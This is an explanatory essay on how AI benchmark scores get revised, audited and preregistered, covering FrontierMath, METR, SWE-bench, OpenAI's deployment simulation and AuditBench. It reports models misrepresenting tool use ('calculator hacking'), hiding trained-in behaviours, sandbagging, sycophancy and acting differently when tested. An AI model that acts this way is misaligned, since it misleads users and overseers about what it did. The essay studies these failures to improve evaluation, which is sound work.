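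People also make mistakes when they write answer keys. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems with answers that a program can check. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

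| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4, the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the update | 295 | 43 |

Errors of this kind probably lower models' scores much more often than they raise them. The answers are exact, often a single whole number, so a model will match a wrong key only if it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Removing bad problems also raises scores. If a model had solved 20 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and none of the seven that Epoch AI removed, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% before anyone corrected an answer.

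We would therefore expect scores to go up. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary of the update by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with that expectation. Anyone who compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second will overstate how fast models are improving at maths.

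### METR's new tasks and corrected curve

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It depends on how long humans take to complete each task as well as on the model's results. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switched to different software for running the tests.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
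| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR first published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. When it ran the model on the old tasks with the new software, the estimate was 270 minutes. The change of software therefore coincided with a drop of 19 minutes, and the change of tasks with a rise of 50, to 320 minutes, though METR warns that some of the movement is random noise. The uncertainty is much larger than either change. The 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and is 170 to 729 minutes on the new one.

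Comparisons between models changed more than Opus 4.5's own figure did. Its time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. Dividing Opus 4.5's new figure by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, which is wrong on both suites. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the two series apart on its chart, but the mistake is easy to make because an answer to a reader's question on the same page still gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which appears to be the old figure.

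The revision also made recent progress look faster. Because estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time from 2023 onwards dropped from 165 days to 131. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* called faster progress the most relevant news in the update. But METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time was about 196 days on either suite, though METR had to reuse the old figures for the earliest models.

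Five weeks later, METR changed its figures again, this time without running any new attempts. On 3 March, it corrected a mistake in the statistical model that turns passes and failures into a time horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains that it fits each AI model's results with the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. METR's software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, where few results constrain it. If the curve is too flat, it crosses 50% at too long a task length.

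The slope, β, affects the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. In a hypothetical example, a model that succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks would fall to 50% at 8 hours if β = 1, but at 11.3 hours if β = 0.8.

Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February and showed a higher figure for the eleven days before the correction. The model's time horizon is now listed as 11 hours 59 minutes. The January figures in the table above also predate the correction.

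Further revisions are likely, even without any change in the models. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other times are estimates, and METR thinks many of the longest are too high. Capping every task at eight hours would lower recent time horizons by 10% to 15%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few AI research tasks.

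### Two leaders on ARC-AGI-3

A revision can alter which model ranks first even when the scores change only slightly. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small games without instructions. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them. In the paper's March version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%. In the 20 April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%.

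With this kind of scoring, changing the human figures or the formula is enough to change a recorded game's score. The best launch score rose by only 0.13 percentage points, but that is about a third of the original figure. In both versions, frontier models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. The versions differ on which company was ahead, so a writer who names the leader at launch needs to say which version the scores come from.

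### Checking only the failures

If reviewers examine only the results that went against the model, the corrected score can be biased even when every correction is accurate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how this could happen. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a model receives a description of a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check its fix. In the six months to February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

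OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. One test, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

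The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. Looking at failures was a sensible way to answer OpenAI's question, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores instead of publishing corrected ones. But correcting a model's score with the results of such an audit would be a mistake, because reviewers who look only at failures can find reasons to raise the score but none to lower it.

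A hypothetical model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and fails all 82 of the flawed ones. A review of its passes would find 20 incomplete fixes, also a hypothetical number, that the tests were too weak to catch.

| Correction | Passes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Remove the 82 flawed failures | 400 | 418 | 95.7% |
| Also count the 20 bad passes as failures | 380 | 418 | 90.9% |
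| Remove the 20 tasks instead | 380 | 398 | 95.5% |

The one-sided correction adds 15.7 points, and checking the passes removes 4.8 of them. The last row shows that reviewers also have to decide what to do with a bad pass. Deleting the task removes nearly all of the penalty for the model's incomplete fix.

The example assumes that the model failed every flawed task, which may be too generous. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and the model's reasoning on one of them used knowledge of a later version of the software. If the example model had passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, removing all 82 would leave it with 369 passes out of 418, or 88.3%. Two models that both start at 80% can therefore differ by more than 7 points after the same tasks are removed.

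Benchmarks do sometimes pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The audit began with an automated filter of all 731 public tasks, rather than a list of failures. The filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. After closer review, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%, or about 69 tasks.

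Models also passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. That leaves about 144 failures, so at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks must have been among the passes. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy an unfair test, but an audit of failures alone would have missed all of them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

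A one-sided review can make a safety test's score less accurate. If 200 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a grader with FAR.AI's error rates will flag about 171 replies as harmful, of which 153 are real jailbreaks and 18 are false alarms. It will miss the other 47 jailbreaks. A developer who reviews only the flagged replies will correctly clear the 18 false alarms, but this will lower the reported success rate from 17.1% to 15.3%, further from the true rate of 20%. Reviewing a random sample of all the replies, including those the grader marked as safe, would avoid this.

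### What a revised score is good for

The case for revising scores is that a corrected key measures the model better, and people who still use the model need the better figure. When METR doubled the number of long tasks, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use. Keeping a known error so that old and new scores stay comparable would also make every later comparison wrong.

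Whether a developer followed its release rule depends on the score it had at the time, even if the answer key is later corrected. Suppose the rule is to release a model only if it scores below 50% on a test of hacking skill. The model scores 54%, the developer releases it anyway, and a later correction to the key lowers the score to 46%. The corrected score suggests the model is less skilled at hacking than it first appeared, but the developer still broke its rule. If the scores were reversed, the developer would have followed its rule and released a model that was more dangerous than it knew. The corrected score would then be a reason to add safeguards, but not a good reason to accuse the developer of ignoring the danger.

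Whether the developer should have known is a separate question that depends partly on how hard the error was to find. METR publishes its analysis code, so an outsider could have spotted the unwanted penalty before METR did. The errors in FrontierMath were harder to catch. Checking a single problem can take a specialist hours, and Epoch AI had help from AI models in finding the errors. OpenAI likewise says that better models have made flaws in coding tests easier to detect than they were even a short time ago.

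Some revisions also change what a test measures instead of correcting a mistake. An answer key for a maths problem can be plainly wrong, but toxicity is partly a matter of convention. When Perspective API's score for a sentence fell between 2020 and 2023, the older version may have been mistaken or the standard may have changed. METR says its new suite estimates a slightly different quantity from the old one. In such cases, the old score can still be correct for what the old test measured, and it would be a mistake to treat the new score as a correction.

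## Predictions and test plans fixed before the results are seen

METR's standard rule for counting cheating settled one choice before the results came in. A preregistered plan can settle the rest, including the tests and the predictions, and readers can later check the results against it. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) reports that most countries require such plans for clinical trials, and that many journals and funders in fields such as psychology require or encourage them.

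The practice is newer in AI evaluation. AISI has said that preregistration speeds up its work without lowering quality, but published plans from AI developers seem to be rare. The most detailed is probably one that OpenAI filed in March 2026, in which it predicted how often its next model would misbehave.

### What a plan has to fix

A vague plan gives little protection. If a developer registers only that it will test resistance to jailbreaks, it can still choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark after seeing the scores. A useful plan fixes at least six things:

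| What to fix | Example | Later choice it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated snapshot | Reporting whichever snapshot did best |
| Tests | Named datasets, with version and number of items | Leaving out tests the model failed |
| Settings | Prompts, temperature, limits on tokens and retries | Trying several set-ups and reporting the most flattering |
| Exclusions | Rerun an unreadable reply once, then drop it | Discarding awkward replies |
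| Scoring rule | The grader's instructions and the formula for the score | Deciding how to count cheating once the totals are known |
| Threshold | Release only if the score is below 50% | Moving the limit to fit the score |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers specify the exact model snapshot, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4. For open-weight models, they also give a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, add a rule for abandoning a model. In their own study, they planned to discard any model that gave unusable replies more than half the time.

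Preregistration does nothing about contamination or an incorrect answer key, but the plan can commit the evaluator to publishing both the original and the corrected score.

The date on a plan also means little if the evaluators could already have seen the results. A clinical trial takes months or years to produce data, but an evaluator can test a public language model in an afternoon, look at the scores and then file a plan that predicts them.

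### The PREP-Eval protocol

PREP-Eval is a general procedure for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. Its ten authors include researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Stanford University and the European Commission's AI Office. They took its structure from CRISP-DM, a standard procedure for data-mining projects from the late 1990s, and divided it into six phases:

1. *Goals.* The evaluators say why they are running the evaluation and what would count as success.
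2. *Design.* They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
3. *Plan.* They set out the timeline and resources, collect comments, and register the plan.
4. *Data collection.* They run a pilot, then the full test.
5. *Analysis.* They carry out the planned analysis, estimate the uncertainty and look into unusual results.
6. *Conclusions.* They complete the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

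In the design phase, evaluators are asked to name the quantity they want to estimate. This matters most for red-teaming, where a team can easily just count the failures it finds. Carro and colleagues argue that the team should instead estimate the risk, which depends on how likely and how harmful those failures are.

The PREP-Eval protocol describes plans as "not carved in stone", so evaluators can change a plan after registering it if they document the changes. They can keep the registration private or share it with a review board, which may be necessary for tests of dangerous capabilities. Carro and colleagues prefer public registration where possible because it discourages people from registering a test they have already run. If a reviewer asked for a change to the plan, the finished results might no longer match it.

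Carro and colleagues complain that the largest developers' system cards say very little about why the developer chose the reported benchmarks or whether it ran others. PREP-Eval would help with that if developers used it, but so far there is no evidence that it changes what they report. Five of the paper's six worked examples apply the protocol retrospectively to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that people can fill in the forms for many kinds of evaluation. Reuel and colleagues address the same problem with evaluation cards that describe published results, and they leave commitments made before a run to preregistration systems.

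### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

Many preregistered plans say only what the researchers will measure and which way they expect the result to go. OpenAI's plan also predicted the numbers. The company announced the method, called deployment simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and has begun to use it in its safety reviews before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

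1. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
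5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the real rates with the forecast.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, came from having the model continue conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2. It covered 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate and encouragement of self-harm, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The forecast was compared with about 700,000 real conversations from 7 to 21 days after release.

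Models are less likely to recognize real conversations as tests, which matters because they may behave differently when they recognize one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of ordinary evaluations.

The sample leaves out business accounts, developers' use through the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

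### The scoring rule and the two baselines

Suppose the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is a rate p, and the graders then find K cases in N real replies. OpenAI's plan scored the forecast with the binomial negative log-likelihood, averaged over replies:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

The loss measures how surprising the real count would be to someone who believed the forecast. Lower is better, and the loss is lowest when the forecast equals the real rate, K/N. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by reporting a higher or lower rate than they expect.

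The plan included two baselines for judging the loss. The first assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, and the primary hypothesis was that the predictions would beat it. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a test set in OpenAI's system cards that contains real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers only nine of the kinds of harmful content.

The Challenging Prompts baseline was rather weak. Models fail much more often on deliberately difficult prompts than in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert one rate into the other. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the results of three earlier models, too few for a reliable fit, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's failure rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000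 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

One of the three earlier models was GPT-5. OpenAI published its results on Challenging Prompts in August 2025 but later changed the graders, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed rates that could be compared with those for GPT-5.4. This was the right choice for fitting a line, but the recomputed rates, such as 24.1% unsafe replies for harassment, are retrospective scores, not the ones OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5. The paper prints only the new rates, so it doesn't show how much the change of graders affected them.

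### Three analyses of the same forecast

OpenAI filed its forecasts on 6 March and replaced them on 20 April with new ones from a more realistic simulation. By then GPT-5.4 had been in use for about six weeks, but Williams and colleagues say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines.

| Forecasts | Better than Challenging Prompts | Better than the previous model's rates |
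|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March, before release | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.135 | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.642 |
| Filed 20 April, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | 12 of 20, p = 0.199 |
| Corrected with outcomes known | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 | 11 of 20, p = 0.657 |

If the simulation were no better than a baseline, each category's difference in loss would be equally likely to favour either. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to assign the differences to the two sides. The p-value is the share of these in which the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed. That share was 69 of 512 for the March forecasts, 3 of 512 for the April forecasts and 24 of 512 after the corrections.

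Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4. They don't show that simulation beats either baseline, but with so few categories, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot in the system card.

Even the March date isn't entirely clear. Williams and colleagues say that the filing came before the release. But they measured real use from 12 to 26 March and describe this period as 7 to 21 days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. Thomas and colleagues also list 5 March. Time zones or a gradual rollout may explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the test, because all the measured conversations took place after 6 March.

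The April forecasts support a narrower claim than their p-value of 0.006 suggests. They are outcome-blinded, so if nobody looked at the results, the team can't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But the forecasts depend on a simulation that didn't exist at release, so they don't show what OpenAI could have predicted then. The Challenging Prompts baseline they beat also contained a mistake, and correcting it later made the baseline stronger.

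The corrected figures are the best estimate of how the methods compare, but the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, which can make a review one-sided. Both corrections hurt OpenAI's own method, so that bias is unlikely here. Williams and colleagues still say nobody should call the 0.047 confirmatory.

The second mistake shows that a single wrong number can change the result of such a comparison. The April plan listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Applying the scoring rule to both numbers shows that this error accounts for essentially all of the change in the primary result between April and the final analysis. The rule gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, and fabricated facts were the most common kind, at 322 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. Because of this weighting, a good forecast of a rare but serious harm has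 little effect on the average.

### A 92% success rate, mostly in hindsight

The most widely quoted result is more favourable. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. The figure comes from 13 cases in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

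Nobody can know before release which rates will change that much, so a developer couldn't have said in advance which forecasts the 92% would apply to. Without the filter, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%). Most of these cases are also retrospective, since they concern GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI analyzed after their release.

| Release | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
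|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, retrospective | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2, retrospective | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4, outcome-blinded | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

For the one release with blinded forecasts, the two methods did equally well overall. The simulation correctly predicted all four large changes, compared with two for the other method, but that is a very small sample.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates range from under 1 to over 300 per 100,000, so a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too.

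### The worst miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate more than tripled. Assuming no change would have given a much closer prediction.

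To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations inside the simulation. A faithful simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates differed. This mismatch accounted for much of the total error, especially in the categories with the worst forecasts. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that their system for generating replies differed from the one ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this.

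Tools are harder to simulate than conversation, because a search or a file may give a different result the second time. In a separate study of coding work by OpenAI's staff, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for the real work only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also see the original files, past responses and other context, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet used the method to make a preregistered forecast and checked it against real use.

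### Would the audit have caught calculator hacking?

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI learned of it only after release. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and they write that the audit "would have surfaced" it before release. They call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

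An audit will probably do better on a known failure than on an unknown one. The people who build it may have had the known case in mind, and they also know which finding matters. A real audit before launch might flag fifty odd patterns, and someone would have to decide which of them deserved attention without knowing which would turn out to matter.

Another problem is that researchers can replay only the failures that somebody noticed. For example, a model might have ten new faults, three conspicuous and seven subtle. If the audit has a 90% chance of catching each conspicuous fault and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one, it will catch 3.4 of the ten on average. But if users discover only the three conspicuous faults, a replay will make the audit appear to catch 90% of faults.

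OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4 has a related weakness. The plan included a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate. An automated audit of real conversations tested this and found none. But if the audit couldn't recognize some new kind of misbehaviour, the prediction would look correct even if that misbehaviour exceeded the rate.

### Blind tests with planted faults

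A fairer test of an audit uses faults that someone else has planted. The auditors don't know what to look for, and the organizers know how many faults there are, so they can count the ones that nobody finds.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained not to admit it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools, which had another model write varied openings for the tested model to continue.

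The 58.0% success rate is probably a little high, because it is the best result among 13 set-ups and Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models whose behaviours also appear in the final results. Even so, the agent failed in about two-fifths of attempts, which replaying one famous failure would not have revealed. People may do better, since three of four human teams working blind succeeded in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

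A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and stronger training against confessing largely removed their benefit. These percentages therefore can't be applied to OpenAI's audit.

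Blind trials are also hard to repeat, because a team that has seen the answers is no longer blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team could tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It used ten models and one team, which the paper says is too little to estimate a detection rate. Several methods looked promising, but the team tried them only after learning the answers, and the paper warns that such analysis "is not blinded detection".

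### How rare a fault the audit can find

OpenAI predicted no new kinds of misbehaviour above a minimum rate. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in the roughly 700,000 real conversations they sampled. Misbehaviour with a true rate of 10 in 700,000 will often occur fewer than 10 times in such a sample by chance, so the minimum rate has to be higher than that.

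| True rate | Expected cases in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007% | 5 | 97% |
| 0.0014% | 10 | 46% |
| 0.0021% | 15 | 7% |
| 0.0029% | 20 | 0.5% |

The plan allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% risk for each. The threshold is therefore about 20 expected cases, a rate of 0.00286%, or roughly 1 reply in 35,000.

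The weak point is the assumption that the audit catches every fault with ten or more cases. If the audit had only a 40% chance of detecting each case, and needed to detect ten to catch a fault, the threshold would rise to about 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000. OpenAI could check the assumption by having someone outside the audit team plant faulty replies at a known rate.

The threshold also applies to conversations after release. Williams and colleagues had only about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to build the simulation from. With one reply from each, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.01%.

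For example, the predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, so a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about three cases. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the audit might well have missed it, even though users were about to encounter it at 20 times the predicted rate.

Simulations will probably miss much rarer faults. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they say simulation can't replace tests aimed at rare dangers.

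### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues have a way to stop people from running a test first and registering it later. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then apply it to the first qualifying model that comes out. They can't have seen the results when they register, because nobody outside the developer has access to the model yet.

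Their concern is with researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, as safety evaluators do when a model grades replies. Such a researcher can reword the prompt or change the settings until the model gives the desired answer. Statisticians call this p-hacking. Thomas and colleagues tested the remedy on two tasks in which the desired answer was false:

- The model had to say which of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The true share was presumably zero, and 3% or more counted as a false result.
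- The model had to say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, for 100 pairs of days. The second day should win about half the time, and 53% or more counted as a false result.

They ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and registered their plan on 25 March 2026. Six more qualifying models appeared by the end of May. The first, Grok 4.20, appeared on 31 March and provided the confirmatory test.

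| | Peer reviews | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| False results, all models | 23 | 44 |
| Gone on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Confirmatory test: gone on Grok 4.20 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

In the confirmatory test, then, 6 of 7 false results disappeared. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%.

Many of the false results on calories may have been luck. A model that guessed at random on all 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false results would vanish on a second try, which is very close to the observed 72.7%. Filtering out lucky results is useful, but this task gives little evidence that the method also stops prompts that reliably push models towards a false answer.

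The count of seven also depends on which model is used as the starting point, which the plan, though careful, didn't specify. The count comes from configurations that produced false results on GPT-5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of existing models. If the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, is used instead, all 5 false results disappeared on Grok 4.20. The published figure is the less flattering one, so there is no reason for suspicion.

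Waiting for a new model helps only if the researchers also commit to a procedure. On Grok 4.20, two configurations gave false results for calories that they hadn't given on GPT-5.4, and anyone free to search would have found them. Four of the six later models had at least one such configuration. The delay is modest, since a researcher who registered on a random day during the study would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model.

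The method suits outside evaluators better than developers, who can test a model for months before anyone else sees it. A developer would have to commit to its predictions and test plan before it had a version worth testing. Publishing the test items early would also let developers train on them, so a safety evaluator might publish the rules and keep the prompts private.

### Stale plans, unknown failures and selective registration

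Plans go out of date, as the prime-number prompt did between two snapshots of GPT-4. Forecasts go out of date even faster. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. The remedy is to amend the plan openly and keep the results of each version, as OpenAI did. If it had published only the April analysis or only the corrected one, outsiders would not know that the forecasts made at release had shown no clear advantage.

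The objection that nobody can list a new kind of failure in advance is harder to answer. Preregistration can make a reported score more trustworthy, but it can't make the list of tests complete. If OpenAI had preregistered its tests for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the plan would have contained no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI could have followed it exactly and still released the update. An open-ended audit like the one in deployment simulation can find failures that aren't on the list, but only if they appear in the sampled conversations and the audit detects them.

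Developers also choose what to register. A company could file many private plans and publish the one that turned out well, or register only tests it expects to pass. Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes every plan public after a delay. These measures don't stop a company from registering only tests it expects to pass. A registry also can't verify that a team hadn't already seen the results when it registered its plan. For the April forecasts, readers have to trust OpenAI on this point.

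Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. These forecasts are rough, but an outside group could register one before a developer publishes its own results, and could include the kinds of misbehaviour that the developer left out.

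## Keeping dated records and scoring old and new versions side by side

A plan filed in advance is of little use if nobody can later check what the evaluators ran. Better records would have helped in two cases. METR couldn't re-estimate the time horizons of some older models because those models were no longer available, and OpenAI's forecasting paper reported GPT-5's recomputed failure rates without the original ones.

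### A procedure in five steps

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems with five habits borrowed from software engineering and statistics. Nobody appears to have tried all five together on a safety suite.

1. *Keep the released system.* The developer archives the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software, or guarantees evaluators access to that exact version for a stated period.
2. *Keep the raw results.* Evaluators store the prompts, full replies, settings, answer key, grader version and verdicts.
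3. *Commit to private tests.* They publish a hash of each hidden test before they use it.
4. *Never overwrite a published score.* A corrected score goes beside the old one.
5. *Add a dated row for every change*, with the reason for it.

Weights alone aren't enough for the first step, because standing instructions can change a score, as they probably did for Claude Sonnet 5's even-handedness.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model in March and tests it on 1,000 harmful requests. By October, its record looks like this:

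| Date | What the developer scored | Suite | Grader | Safe replies | Reason for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Released version | 1.0.0 | A | 94.0% | Score at release |
| 9 June | The same replies | 1.0.0 | B | 91.2% | More accurate grader |
| 14 July | The same replies, less 12 | 1.0.1 | B | 91.1% | Garbled prompts removed |
| 5 October | Released version, new replies | 2.0.0 | B | 83.5% | New attacks |

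The first row is the release-time score, and the others are retrospective. If the developer had kept a single figure and updated it, a reader in October would see only 83.5% and might conclude that the developer had released the model despite that score.

The suite numbers follow a scheme recommended in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and agencies. Evaluators change the first number when they change the design significantly, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug.

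### HindsightBench's rules for old results

HindsightBench, which tests how far models rely on what they know about a past period, already follows most of these rules. Jia never deletes a row of results. If a provider withdraws a model or a result turns out to be wrong, the row stays in the history with a note explaining why. Testing the same model again in a different set-up creates a new row. Each row records the sampling settings, numerical precision, reasoning mode and other details of the run. Jia also stores the knowledge cutoffs that developers publish, with the date of each check, because developers edit the pages that list them. A script builds the published tables from the stored rows and reports an error if a printed number no longer matches them.

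These records made it possible to measure the effect of a change in scoring. Jia altered the parser, the program that reads a model's structured replies, to accept replies with a stray comma. Results for 13 of the 15 models stayed the same. For one model, the new parser recovered 100 replies and raised the date-trigger effect by 5.8 percentage points. For another, it recovered 10 replies and lowered the effect by 0.2 points. The average change across all 15 models was less than 0.4 points, so a report that gave only the average would have hidden the 5.8-point increase.

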